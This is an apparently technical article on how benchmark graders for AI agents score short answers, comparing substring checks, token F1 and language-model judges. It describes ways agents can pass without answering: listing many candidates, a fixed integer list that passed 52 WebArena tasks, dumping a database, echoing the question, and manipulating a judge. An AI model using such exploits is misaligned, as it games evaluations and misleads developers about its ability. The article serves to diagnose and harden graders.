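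Requiring the reference at a particular position removes part of this freedom. Inspect has a plain substring check, `includes()`, which ignores case by default, and `match()`, which by default requires the reference at the end of the output, according to UK AISI. With `match()`, an agent can still put any text before the reference, but text after it makes the answer fail. If the reference is "63 minutes", "either 53 or 63 minutes" passes and "63 minutes or 53 minutes" fails, even though the agent is equally undecided in both. The rule works better when the task instructions tell the agent to finish with its answer, because the program then tests the agent's conclusion instead of a number it mentioned earlier.

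### Wrong answers that contain the right string

The table uses hypothetical examples to compare plain inclusion with a stricter version that matches whole words. In the stricter version, each word of the reference must be a complete word in the answer, and words that are adjacent in the reference must be adjacent in the answer. This rule applies to references of any length, unlike a branch for very short ones.

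| Required strings | Final answer | Right answer? | Plain inclusion | Whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 minutes | The trip takes 63 minutes. | yes | pass | pass |
| 63 minutes | 63 min | yes | fail | fail |
| 4 | 4/5 stars | yes | pass | fail |
| 0 | 10 | no | pass | fail |
| no | Yes, it is now in stock. | no | pass | fail |
| York | Yorkshire | no | pass | fail |
| York | New York | no | pass | pass |
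| 42 | It is not 42. | no | pass | pass |
| 42 | It is either 42 or 57. | no | pass | pass |
| 42 (posts in the Books forum) | Movies has 42 posts and Books has 57. | no | pass | pass |
| Ann, 12, Bob, 30 | Ann has 30 orders and Bob has 12. | no | pass | pass |

Matching whole words fixes the errors in which the reference is only part of a longer word or number. Ordinary words easily cause these errors, as the yes/no row shows. Under plain inclusion, "no" appears in "now", "know" and "another", so "I do not know" passes. A branch that splits the answer only for one-character references would not prevent this error, because "no" has two characters.

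A check that requires "York" as a whole word would still accept "New York". The test author could also forbid "New York", but then, unlike with the usual check, added text could make an answer fail. The check would also reject the correct answer "York, England, not New York", and the author would have to predict the wrong answers that agents might give.

In the remaining rows, the sentence contains the right words but does not state the right answer. The agent may deny the reference answer, offer it as one of two possibilities, or attach it to the wrong item. A string search cannot tell these statements from correct ones, however it divides the text into words.

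Adding more required strings does not fix the failure in the last row. The program checks for "Ann", "12", "Bob" and "30" separately, so it never checks whether 12 belongs to Ann. Each extra string makes the check harder to pass by accident, but an agent that finds every name and number and mixes them up still passes. An author could instead require "Ann: 12" and "Bob: 30", which ties each number to its name. The correct answer "Ann has 12 orders and Bob has 30" would then fail, so the author has to specify the format, as with exact match.

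A structured answer can keep paired values together however the agent phrases its sentences. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* page describes a final response that contains the operation performed, its status and the retrieved data. If the data list each customer with an order count, a program can check each customer's count separately.

### Negation, listing and guessing

Zhu and colleagues propose three requirements for benchmarks that use substring matching. The check should handle negation, such as "not" or "negative". It should not pass an agent for listing every possible answer. The reference answer should be complex enough that an agent cannot guess it. They score WebArena and τ-bench 0 on all three.

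A 0 means that the benchmark lacks a safeguard, but it doesn't show how often agents benefit from the gap. Zhu and colleagues ran test agents that return nothing or output all the available data, which gives some evidence on guessing and listing. They don't report how many wrong answers passed because the program ignored a "not". In both scorecards, they base the guessing score on the fact that some tasks have an empty or null reference, which is a more extreme problem than a short reference.

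Negation is hard to handle with more string rules. A rule that fails any answer with "not" near the reference would wrongly reject "63 minutes, not counting traffic", and it would miss "42 is wrong" and "anything but 42". It would also miss "isn't" in text split by the Python function `word_tokenize`, which turns the word into "is" and "n't".

Exact match rejects most negated answers without needing a negation rule, because the extra words make the answer differ from the reference. Zhu and colleagues cite GAIA as an example of good practice here. Its scorer rejects "not 42" when the reference is 42, because the whole answer must parse as a number. Exact match also prevents an agent from passing by listing several candidates when the reference is a single answer.

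It is much less effective against guessing. If a question has only two possible answers, an agent that picks one at random is right half the time under either kind of check. The test author has to fix this by changing the question, for example to ask how many products are in stock instead of whether any are.

Wang and colleagues recommend exact or near-exact matching instead of substring matching for short answers. They also tell benchmark developers to test their graders with answers that should fail. The wrong answers in the table could serve as such tests. A long reference string makes accidental matches less likely, but a negated answer can still pass. For example, "Samantha Jones does not have the most cancellations" contains "Samantha Jones".

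## Fuzzy match by word overlap or by a language model

For a fuzzy match, developers measure how close the final answer is to the reference by counting the characters that differ, counting the words the two texts share (token F1), or asking a language model whether the texts mean the same thing. Readers can't tell from the name how a check works. For example, `fuzzy_match` in the Python library llmp normalizes both strings as SQuAD's script does and passes if either contains the other, so "6" passes against "63 minutes".

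### Similarity by characters

Character comparisons usually use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, say 0.85, and every answer that reaches it passes. FutureAGI's *What Is Fuzzy Match?*, a vendor's glossary entry, recommends such scores for cases where a small edit should not fail a correct result. For example, the misspelled name "Samatha Jones" scores 0.93 against "Samantha Jones".

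Language models rarely misspell a name they can copy from a page. They are more likely to report a wrong number, which can differ from the right one by a single character. If the reference answer is "63 minutes", the wrong answer "53 minutes" has a character similarity of 0.9 and the correct answer "63 min" only 0.6, so any threshold low enough to accept the correct answer also accepts the wrong one.

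### Token F1

Token F1 compares whole words. The program normalizes both texts, splits them into words and counts the shared words, *s*. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. For an answer of |*a*| words and a reference of |*r*| words,

*P* = *s* / |*a*|

*R* = *s* / |*r*|

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is precision, the share of the answer's words that the reference contains. *R* is recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. If the texts share no words, the score is 0.

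Suppose the reference is "Lisbon". The answer "Lisbon" has a precision and recall of 1, so its F1 score is 1. A list of ten cities with one-word names, including Lisbon, also has a recall of 1, but its precision is 1/10, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1, or about 0.18. A required-substring check would pass this list. Whether the lower F1 score discourages listing depends on the score an agent could expect from a single guess.

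The formula lowers the score of an answer that includes an explanation in the same way. A ten-word sentence that ends in "Lisbon" also scores 0.18, because the formula treats nine harmless words the same as nine wrong cities.

The table compares character and F1 scores on short and long references. The character scores use the strings as written, and the F1 scores use SQuAD's normalization.

| Reference | Final answer | Right answer? | Character similarity | Token F1 |
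|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 minutes | 63 min | yes | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 63 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | yes | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 63 minutes | 53 minutes | no | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chuck Berry released his first studio album, After School Session, in 1957. | 1957 | yes | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| the same | the same sentence, but with 1958 | no | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| The item is in stock | The item is not in stock | no | 0.83 | 0.89 |
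| Ann has 12 orders and Bob has 30 | Ann has 30 orders and Bob has 12 | no | 0.88 | 1.00 |

These examples are deliberately hard, but the scoring errors share a cause. Both scores weight every character or word equally, while the meaning of an answer often depends on one digit or one "not". That digit or word affects the score less as the reference gets longer. Token F1 also ignores word order, so the answer that swaps Ann's and Bob's orders gets a full score.

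The Chuck Berry reference comes from an AIcrowd contest. Participants complained in a forum post, *Ground Truth (ans_full) and Auto Eavluation*, that the contest's script had marked the bare answer "1957" wrong. They blamed the wording of a system prompt, so a language model probably did the grading. Token F1 would also have given the answer a low score, 0.15. A test author who plans to use word overlap should store only "1957" as the reference, not the full sentence.

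### WebArena asks a language model

WebArena uses `fuzzy_match` for answers that people write in many formats. This check sends the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer to a language model, called an LLM judge in this role. The prompt describes the task as helping a teacher grade a student, who may use different wording, by deciding whether the two answers are semantically equivalent. The model ends its response with "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns the point.

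One WebArena task asks for the walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh. The answer is fuzzy-matched twice by a language model, once against "walking: 2h58min" and once against "driving: 21min". The model can accept "2 hour 58 minutes" or "2:58" for the walking time. If the agent swaps the two times, the model can mark the answer wrong, whereas a search for the two numbers would pass it.

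The judge can also miss an error that every string check would catch. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a journey to Logan airport that takes 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and stated no total. The judge accepted the answer.

Exact match would have rejected this answer, and so would a search for "63". Its token F1 is about 0.07, since the only word it shares with the reference is "minutes". The answer doesn't give a total, so to reject it the judge had to add 45 and 8 and compare the sum with 63. Without that addition, an answer that names both parts of the journey and gives plausible times looks much like a correct one.

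Zhu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether WebArena validated its LLM judge. In their main text, they write that WebArena uses the judge without validating its accuracy or consistency. In their assessment table, they give WebArena the point for validation because the WebArena paper measures the judge's accuracy in an appendix.

In its appendix, WebArena compares 40 of the GPT-4 judge's verdicts with human verdicts and reports that 39 agree. It also tests the judge on 900 date comparisons and 900 duration comparisons, generated by a program that varied the formats and used random wrong values as negative examples. GPT-4 judged all of them correctly. This is evidence of accuracy, so the table is closer to the truth than the main text. But the checklist item also requires self-consistency, and the appendix doesn't report whether the judge gives the same verdict when it sees the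 same answer again.

The tests were also easier than the actual grading, because a random wrong duration is usually far from the right one and no generated example required the judge to add two durations. Dates and durations account for 49 of the 82 tasks that need the judge. For the other 33, the evidence is the 40 verdicts checked by hand. With a sample that small, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%.

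### Why newer benchmarks use judges

OpenAI's BrowseComp has become a common test for agents that search the open web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes its 1,266 questions as hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify. An LLM judge grades the agent's responses. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart, reuses and reprints the grading prompt. The judge first extracts the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one. It then explains whether this answer differs meaningfully from the reference and ends with "yes" or "no". The prompt tells the judge not to solve the problem itself or argue for any answer other than the reference.

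This design combines a short reference with a free-form response. *OpenResearcher* (2026), which trains research agents, justifies it by arguing that short, well-defined references make the comparison largely unambiguous and that a judge can recognize equivalent wordings and numbers. Unlike string rules, a judge can match "UK" with "United Kingdom" even if nobody has stored the alias.

The advantage of a language-model judge grows when questions come in many languages. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) contains 423 browsing questions in 13 languages. SQuAD's normalization deletes "a", "an" and "the", which doesn't help with a German answer, and a developer would have to write and test new rules for each language. *HyperBrowseComp* instead gives the judge all accepted answers and instructs it to focus on meaningful differences. It still includes only questions with a single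 short answer, partly to reduce disagreement in judging.

Researchers now use language-model judges even on benchmarks that come with a string check. *DAGent* (2026) replaces GAIA's scorer with a short equivalence prompt to keep its grading consistent across benchmarks. It grades with GPT-4o-mini and uses GPT-4.1 for borderline cases. *BrowseMaster* (2025) uses GPT-4o for GAIA and a different model, xVerify-9B, for BrowseComp. *OpenResearcher* reports "exact-match accuracy" on GAIA and other benchmarks, but uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers match. Two GAIA scores may therefore come from different checks, even if both papers call the metric exact match.

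### How SimpleQA Verified handles numbers and extra text

A judge's prompt may be vague about how much difference to tolerate. BrowseComp's prompt accepts a number within "a small margin of error" but doesn't define "small", so the judge has to decide. An error of 1% is probably harmless for a population of several million, but an error of one in the number of films in a series makes the answer wrong.

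Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) wrote more precise grading rules for *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which tests the facts a model can recall without searching. The judge, GPT-4.1, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. To find where the original grading prompt was unclear, the team had the judge grade each response ten times at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and then read the responses whose grades varied most.

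Many of these responses gave an approximate number. For example, one question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. A model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour, and the reference was 200. The team now writes an acceptable range into each numeric reference. Counts up to 50 generally have to be exact, medium-sized quantities can differ by about 1% in either direction, and very large ones by about 5%. The judge rejected an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers under the old prompt, when the reference was 8,282, but now accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365.

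The ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, so a change in tolerance can change a score as much as a modest improvement in the model. Some ranges are hard to defend. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the judge may accept an answer that is off by 100,000.

These scores are also called F1, but they combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and don't measure word overlap. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the plain percentage correct for the research group's own runs of the benchmark because it is easier to interpret.

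Other responses confused the judge by adding information. Haas and colleagues tell it to grade only the part that directly answers the question, and to mark a response as not attempted if it offers several candidates without committing to one. *ContextBudget* (2026), which studies agents with limited memory, uses a stricter prompt that accepts a more detailed answer only if the extra information is correct. An agent that gives the right name with a wrong birth year should pass under Haas and colleagues' prompt but fail under the stricter one. The stricter prompt also requires the judge to check the birth year, which the reference may not contain.

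### How often judges agree with people

To validate a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers. Three studies besides WebArena report roughly comparable agreement percentages. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade answers against the correct answers in existing datasets. *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents remember long tasks. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on obscure knowledge and uses three verdicts instead of two, which leaves more room for disagreement.

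| Study | Judge | Answers checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4 | 40 | 97.5% |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | GPT-4o | 235 | 90.2% and 86.0%, with two raters |
| *AMA-Bench* | Qwen3-32B | 300 | 92.7% |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | GPT-5.6 Sol | answers from four models | 90.1% to 93.4% |

People also disagree with each other, so 100% agreement is not a realistic standard. The GPT-4o study is the most useful here because it measured how often raters disagreed with each other and with the judge. Its two raters disagreed with each other on 4.3% of the answers, while the judge disagreed with one on 9.8% and the other on 14.0%, about two to three times as often.

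Disagreements between a judge and people on individual answers partly cancel out in a benchmark score. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the judge disagreed with people on about 8% of answers, but it raised the share of fully correct answers by only 1.4 percentage points on average and did not change the ranking of the four models. It scored all four too high, with the largest gap, 2.0 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the judge. That larger gap could be chance, given only four models and such small differences, but it is a reason to check the grades when a model grades itself.

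*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on short answers from browsing agents, the task most relevant here. Two experts graded 800 answers, and the team ran nine judge settings on the same answers. The correlation with the experts ranged from 0.73 for Kimi-K2.6 without extended reasoning to 0.86 for GLM-5, also without it. If half the answers were right and the judge's errors were balanced, these correlations would correspond to agreement on about 86% and 93% of answers.

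More reasoning didn't reliably improve the judges. It raised Kimi-K2.6's score from 0.73 to 0.84 but slightly lowered the scores of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Developers can't assume the newest or most expensive setting will be the most accurate, but they can test a judge on a few hundred answers for much less than it costs to run the agents.

### What changes when the judge changes

Unlike the result of a string check, a language-model judge's verdict depends on the model, its version, the prompt and sometimes chance. In the main results of Aji and colleagues, each model graded its own answers. To measure the effect of the judge model, they had three other judge setups regrade all 3,384 saved responses with the same prompt. Each setup's verdicts matched the originals on at least 98.8% of responses, and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

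That is reassuring, but agreement is easy on this benchmark because the models answered only about 21% of the questions correctly, and most wrong answers are plainly different from the reference. Disagreement is more common among the answers that passed. Kimi K2 Thinking rejected 34 of the 723 answers that the original judges had accepted, or 4.7%. Overall accuracy was 21.9% with the most lenient of the three judges and 20.6% with the strictest, so the choice of judge alone changed the score by 1.3 points. These figures pool eight combinations of model and search tool, so they don't rule out a larger effect on one model's score.

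Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of reliable grading than agreement with people, because the judges can make the same mistake. *ContextBudget* calls its grading reliable because two judges with identical prompts differed by less than 1%, but they would also have agreed if both had failed to add 45 and 8.

Differences between judges matter more when the text is long. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) rejected the idea of having a judge give each research report a single score, citing earlier findings that such scores can vary noticeably between judge models. It grades individual table cells by fixed rules, which people can check in a dispute. ServiceNow also dropped the judge from its version of WebArena to make results reproducible.

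A language model judge also reads text written by the agent it grades, so that text could manipulate the grade. Zhu and colleagues mark WebArena down for having no protection against this.

Developers who keep a language model as the judge can at least use a fixed version of it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) names the exact GPT-4o release that graded its answers and sets the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness. WebArena also named a specific GPT-4 release, but Miyai and colleagues use GPT-4o for `fuzzy_match` in WebChoreArena, so the same function name now refers to two judges. Fixing the version works only while the provider still offers that model. If developers also publish the agents' final answers, other researchers can regrade them all with a new judge and measure how much the scores change.

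## Passing by listing many candidate answers

Answer listing means submitting many candidate answers at once so that one of them matches. For example, an agent that has to report how many orders a customer cancelled may never find the right page. Instead of guessing a single number, it can submit "0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10", which passes a required-substring check whenever the reference is a number from 0 to 10.

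### Telling a list of guesses from a full answer

A final answer can mention several things for good reasons. Suppose the question is how many orders a page lists, and the right answer is 42:

- "42 orders, of which three were returned" adds a detail.
- "Probably 42, but the last page loaded slowly" expresses a doubt and still commits to a number.
- "42 (forty-two)" gives one answer in two forms.
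- "41, 42 or 43" leaves the choice to the reader.

Answer listing means giving several candidates for a question that has a single answer, so at most one of them can be right. A list is not answer listing if the question asks for a set, such as all customers who complained. A correct answer then has to be a list, and the agent presents every item on it as right.

A workable test is whether a reader who doesn't know the answer could tell which candidate the agent means. The agent's motive doesn't matter. If the correct answer is 42, an agent that writes "41, 42 or 43" may be honestly reporting how far it got, and a user may prefer that to a confident wrong number. But the agent has not answered the question, and a pass/fail check has to score its response the same as either "42" or a wrong answer such as "57".

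Human graders applied a similar test in 1999, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started a track for question-answering systems. The systems returned strings of up to 50 or 250 bytes, and a person judged whether each string contained a valid answer. NIST's *Assessor Instructions* told judges to accept an answer accompanied by supporting text, or even by "miscellaneous other stuff", but said they should probably reject the answer if the other text "interferes with recognizing the answer".

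The instructions don't mention lists. But if a question asks who invented something, answering with five names clearly interferes with recognizing the inventor, while including a sentence about the invention does not. Because the instructions used the word "probably", the judge had to decide the borderline cases.

For the following year's track, NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* describes the criterion as "no distracting information". One assessor judged all the responses to a given question, which kept the standard the same for every system but meant reading an average of 309.4 responses per question.

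Later editions of the track allowed only one response per question, and judges marked an answer with any extraneous words "inexact" instead of "correct". This rule stops answer listing without making judges decide what distracts a reader, but it also rejects answers that add detail, such as "42 orders, of which three were returned".

### Under a substring check, the probabilities add up

A required-substring check cannot apply the TREC-8 rule because it ignores everything except the required strings. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the agent's best candidate is right, *p*₂ the probability for its second-best, and so on. Only one candidate can be right, so a list of the best *m* candidates contains the right answer with probability

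*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ

and passes at least that often. A single guess has only *p*₁. A list of every possible answer always passes.

The fewer possible answers a question has, the easier it is to pass by listing them. A yes-or-no question has no protection against this, since "yes no" covers both answers. A question that asks for a count has little protection, because most counts on a shop or forum are small.

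An agent can pass a substring check for a name by copying every name on the site into its answer, even though it can't list all possible names. Zhu and colleagues describe WebArena's substring check as vulnerable to this "exhaustive enumeration of the content on the website". Copying is less likely to work when the answer is a total that the agent has to compute, because the total may not appear anywhere on the site.

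Requiring two strings instead of one adds little protection against listing if the program searches for each string separately. Two numbers between 0 and 999 can form a million pairs, so one guess at both will almost certainly fail, but a list of all 1,000 numbers passes for every pair. If the reference were one string, such as "Ann: 12, Bob: 30", the agent would have to list the pairs themselves.

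### An agent that outputs the whole database

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on τ-bench, where the agent serves customers and can access the shop's or airline's database. They compared a "spamming agent" that outputs all the data with a null agent that does nothing. The task counts in brackets are calculated from the benchmark's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks.

| Test agent | Airline | Retail |
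|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% (19 tasks) | 6.0% (7 tasks) |
| Outputs all the data | 40% (20 tasks) | 9.6% (11 tasks) |
| Difference | 2 points (1 task) | 3.6 points (4 tasks) |

Zhu and colleagues write in their summary of findings that τ-bench lets agents list every possible answer and that this overestimates performance by 40%. Most of that 40% does not come from listing, because an agent that does nothing already passes 38% of the airline tasks. Outputting the data lets it pass one more airline task and about four more retail tasks.

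The gain is small because τ-bench also checks the final state of the database. Printing the database doesn't change it, so the spamming agent fails every task that calls for a booking, a return or an exchange. It gains only on tasks that require no change to the database and whose required strings appear there word for word.

A more capable agent could gain more or less than this. Suppose an agent processes a return correctly but quotes the wrong refund, so its reward is 0. If it had also printed every price it looked up, one of them might have been the required string, and the task would have passed. The spamming agent never gets a database change right, so its score doesn't include such cases.

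Repeating the tasks would not expose either test agent. τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of *k* attempts, to reveal agents that succeed only some of the time. An agent that prints the same data every time passes the same tasks every time, so its score is the same for any *k*.

### One fixed answer for every WebArena task

The spamming agent needs access to the data, but Wang and colleagues showed that a list can pass WebArena tasks without any information about them. They first used BenchJack, their auditing tool, to find exploitable flaws in the benchmark, and a coding agent then repaired the grading program. One repair limited answers under the `must_include` check to 4 KB. They then ran BenchJack again on the repaired version.

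It found a single text that passed 52 of the 812 tasks (6.4%). The text lists every integer from 0 to 999, followed by a few common words such as "yes", "no", "none" and "n/a". The agent submits this text on every task without opening a page or reading the question. This passes when the reference answer is one short word or number, such as "2" for a question that starts with "How many".

The share is larger among the tasks that such a text could plausibly pass. Wang and colleagues count 335 tasks scored by string comparison alone. If these include all 52 tasks that the text passes, it passes 15.5% of them.

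WebArena protects very short references by splitting the answer into words, but this doesn't help against a list of integers separated by spaces, because each integer becomes a separate word.

The length limit fails because small numbers take up very little space. The list has 10 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 900 three-digit numbers, with a space between each:

10 × 1 + 90 × 2 + 900 × 3 + 999 = 3,889 characters

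A 4 KB limit allows 4,096 characters, which leaves 207 for the common words. It does rule out a list of all four-digit numbers, which would take about 45,000 characters.

A lower length limit would not solve the problem either, because one low enough to block these lists would also reject ordinary sentences. The integers from 0 to 99 take 289 characters, fewer than many honest answers that include an explanation. The integers from 0 to 19 take 49 bytes, which fits even within TREC's 50-byte limit.

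If a check searches the unsplit text, the list can be even shorter because the numbers can overlap. For example, "1234" contains 12, 23, 34, 123 and 234. A de Bruijn sequence that includes every three-digit string exactly once contains every integer from 0 to 999 in 1,002 characters.

Wang and colleagues continued to alternate attacks and repairs, and within three rounds BenchJack could no longer pass any WebArena task by an exploit. A list of candidate answers might still pass, because BenchJack may not have found every exploit.

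### Why token F1 still rewards listing

Token F1 lowers an answer's score for every word that is not in the reference, so long lists score badly. An agent that is unsure of the answer may still score better with a list than with a single guess, because the guess may score 0.

Take *k* one-word candidates that are equally likely to be right. If the agent submits all of them and nothing else, its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/*k*, so

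F1 = 2 × (1/*k*) × 1 / (1/*k* + 1) = 2 / (*k* + 1)

A single guess among *k* candidates scores 1 with probability 1/*k* and otherwise 0, so it averages 1/*k*. The list scores higher for every *k* above 1. With two candidates, the list scores 0.67 and a single guess averages 0.50. With ten, the list scores 0.18 and a single guess averages 0.10. As *k* grows, the list's score approaches twice the single guess's average.

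Usually one candidate is more likely than the others. A list of the best two scores 2/3 if either is right, so its average is (2/3)(*p*₁ + *p*₂). This is more than *p*₁ when

*p*₂ > *p*₁ / 2

So adding a second candidate raises the expected score if it is more than half as likely as the first. By the same calculation, adding a candidate to a longer list raises the expected score if the candidate's probability is more than half the expected score without it.

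The table applies this to an agent with three one-word candidates whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It shows the average score under each check, assuming that no candidate contains another.

| Submitted | Exact match | Required substring | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely candidate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The two most likely | 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| All three | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

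A single guess has the highest expected score under exact match, the full list under the substring check, and the list of two under token F1. Adding a candidate raises the expected token F1 only if its probability of being correct is more than half the current expected score. The second candidate meets this condition because 0.3 is more than half of 0.50, but the third does not because 0.2 is less than half of 0.53.

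The advantage depends on how the agent writes the list. Under token F1, "Lisbon Porto" has two words and scores 0.67 if either city is right. "Lisbon or Porto" has three words and scores 0.50, which is no better than the average score for guessing one of two equally likely cities. The version that is harder to understand gets the higher score. As a training reward, token F1 would favor a model that drops the "or".

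Some developers use a threshold to turn the score into a pass or fail. A list of *k* one-word candidates that contains the right answer scores 2/(*k* + 1), so a threshold of 0.5 passes lists of up to three. Any threshold above 2/3 rejects even a list of two, but it also rejects "63 min" against "63 minutes", which scores 0.50.

When answers are one word long, scoring by precision alone would remove the incentive to list candidates. A list's expected score would be the average of its candidates' probabilities, which cannot exceed the probability of the best one. But without recall in the formula, "Jones" would get a full score against "Samantha Jones".

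### Questions whose answer is a set

When a question asks for a set, the agent has to decide which candidates to include. For example, a question might ask for all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. If the agent can't confirm a country's figures, it may include the country or leave it out, depending on how cautious it is.

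*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 research questions. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each submitted item with the reference set, so precision, recall and F1 count whole items instead of words, and an "or" between items doesn't lower the score.

Suppose a question asks for the eight planets and an agent lists all eight plus Pluto. A required-substring check gives the answer full marks because all eight names are there, while a check that requires the exact set gives it 0. Its F1 score is 0.94, from a recall of 1 and a precision of 8/9.

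Gupta and colleagues give no partial credit on questions with a single answer. When the question asks for Australia's capital, they fail the answer "Canberra or Sydney" because the agent did not settle on one city. They need a separate rule for this because their F1 formula would give the answer 0.67. They interpret such answers as hedging, in which the agent adds the most famous city in case the user expects it.

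They also report how often each system found every reference item but included at least one wrong one. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows what share of the answers with every reference item also included a wrong one. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| System | Exactly right | Complete, with wrong extras | Share of complete answers with wrong extras |
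|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.09% | 10.30% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro High Reasoning | 65.18% | 8.12% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 High Reasoning | 59.41% | 6.56% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.56% | 9.89% | 14.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.24% | 11.74% | 21.0% |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40.36% | 7.80% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.92% | 5.90% | 18.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.01% | 4.18% | 14.8% |
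| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 16.04% | 2.90% | 15.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.78% | 1.89% | 12.9% |

The published rates in the third column run from 1.89% to 11.74%, and they count only answers that contain every correct item plus wrong extras. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest rate because it rarely found every correct item. Among complete answers, its share with wrong extras is ordinary. o3 Deep Research is unusually high on both measures, with something wrong in about one in five of its complete answers.

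A required-substring check would pass all the answers in the second and third columns, assuming it recognized the wording. The Gemini agent's score would rise from 66.09% to 76.39%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would move from almost three points behind GPT-5 High Reasoning to half a point ahead. Both gaps between those two models are within the margin of error, but the example shows how a check that ignores extra answers favors systems that give more of them.

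These figures leave out some over-inclusion. If an answer misses one correct item and adds three wrong ones, Gupta and colleagues classify it as partially correct, so it isn't in the third column.

They also describe the whole category as hedging, but that is only one possible explanation. An agent that adds Pluto may be uncertain and covering both possibilities, or it may classify Pluto as a planet, and the final answer is the same in both cases. Gupta and colleagues similarly acknowledge that grading only the outcome, without a record of the agent's steps, makes it difficult to distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guessing.

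They rank systems by average F1 and argue that it strictly penalizes agents that output a large number of guesses. This is true of long shots, but the rule for adding a candidate applies to sets as well. If the submitted set has *s* items, the reference has *g* and they share *c*, then

F1 = 2*c* / (*s* + *g*)

When the size of the reference set is known, adding an item raises the expected F1 if the item's probability of being correct is more than half the current expected F1. An agent that expects an F1 of 0.8 gains by adding any item with more than a 40% chance of being correct, even one that is probably wrong. An agent that knows less and expects only 0.3 gains by adding any item with more than a 15% chance, so it has more reason to add doubtful items.

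Whether this is a defect depends on how the user will use the list. A researcher collecting clinical trials for a review may want every candidate with a 40% chance of being right, since discarding a wrong one is easier than finding a missing one. Someone who pastes the list straight into a report would rather have fewer errors. For that user, the share of exactly right answers is a better measure than F1, and Gupta and colleagues publish both.

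An agent can also spread its candidates over several attempts. Gupta and colleagues report that taking eight samples per question instead of one raised the share of exactly right answers from 67.18% to 85.71%. If a question counts as solved when any of the eight samples is right, some of this gain comes from having more guesses, as it does when an agent lists many answers under a substring check. A user who receives eight different answers still has to work out which is correct.

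## Passing with an echo, a default answer or no answer

An agent can pass some tasks without even listing guesses, by repeating the question, giving the same stock phrase every time, or submitting an empty reply. It could do any of these before opening a page, so the answer contains nothing the agent learned from the task's websites or database.

### Questions that contain their own answer

Question echo means repeating the question's words to pass a check whose reference answer appears in the question. Suppose the question is "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" and the reference is "Danube". An agent that submits the question unchanged passes a required-substring check. It would also pass if the reference were "Rhine", so passing is no evidence that the agent knows which river is longer.

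HotpotQA includes comparison questions like this one, but its usual metrics partly guard against echoing. The echoed question fails exact match and gets a token F1 of only 0.25, because it has seven words after SQuAD's normalization and the reference contains just one of them.

The protection disappears if a developer grades the same questions with `includes()`, the substring check in UK AISI's Inspect. An echo passes less often with Inspect's `match()`, which by default requires the reference to come at the end of the answer. If the grader ignores the question mark, an echo passes only when the correct option comes last, which is still about half the time for questions with two options in random order.

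WebArena also has questions of this kind. Of the first 100 of its 812 tasks, three ask for the fastest route through three places, starting from the first place listed. The instruction names all three, so an echo would pass any check that searches for the names separately. Checking the order as well would catch only some echoes, because the fixed starting point leaves two possible orders and the listed one is sometimes right. For example, one task lists Princeton, Yale and Harvard, which is the correct order because Yale lies between the other two.

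Instructions also contain numbers. Five of the same 100 tasks begin "Today is 6/12/2023" and ask how many orders the user completed in some period and how much they cost. Under a plain substring check, an answer that repeats the date matches a count of 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12. It would rarely match the cost as well, but it would for a period without orders if the task's author stored both values as "0".

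No study seems to have measured how often agents pass by echoing the instruction. But a benchmark's developers can count the tasks where an echo would pass if they run the grader with each instruction as the final answer.

### Honest answers repeat the question too

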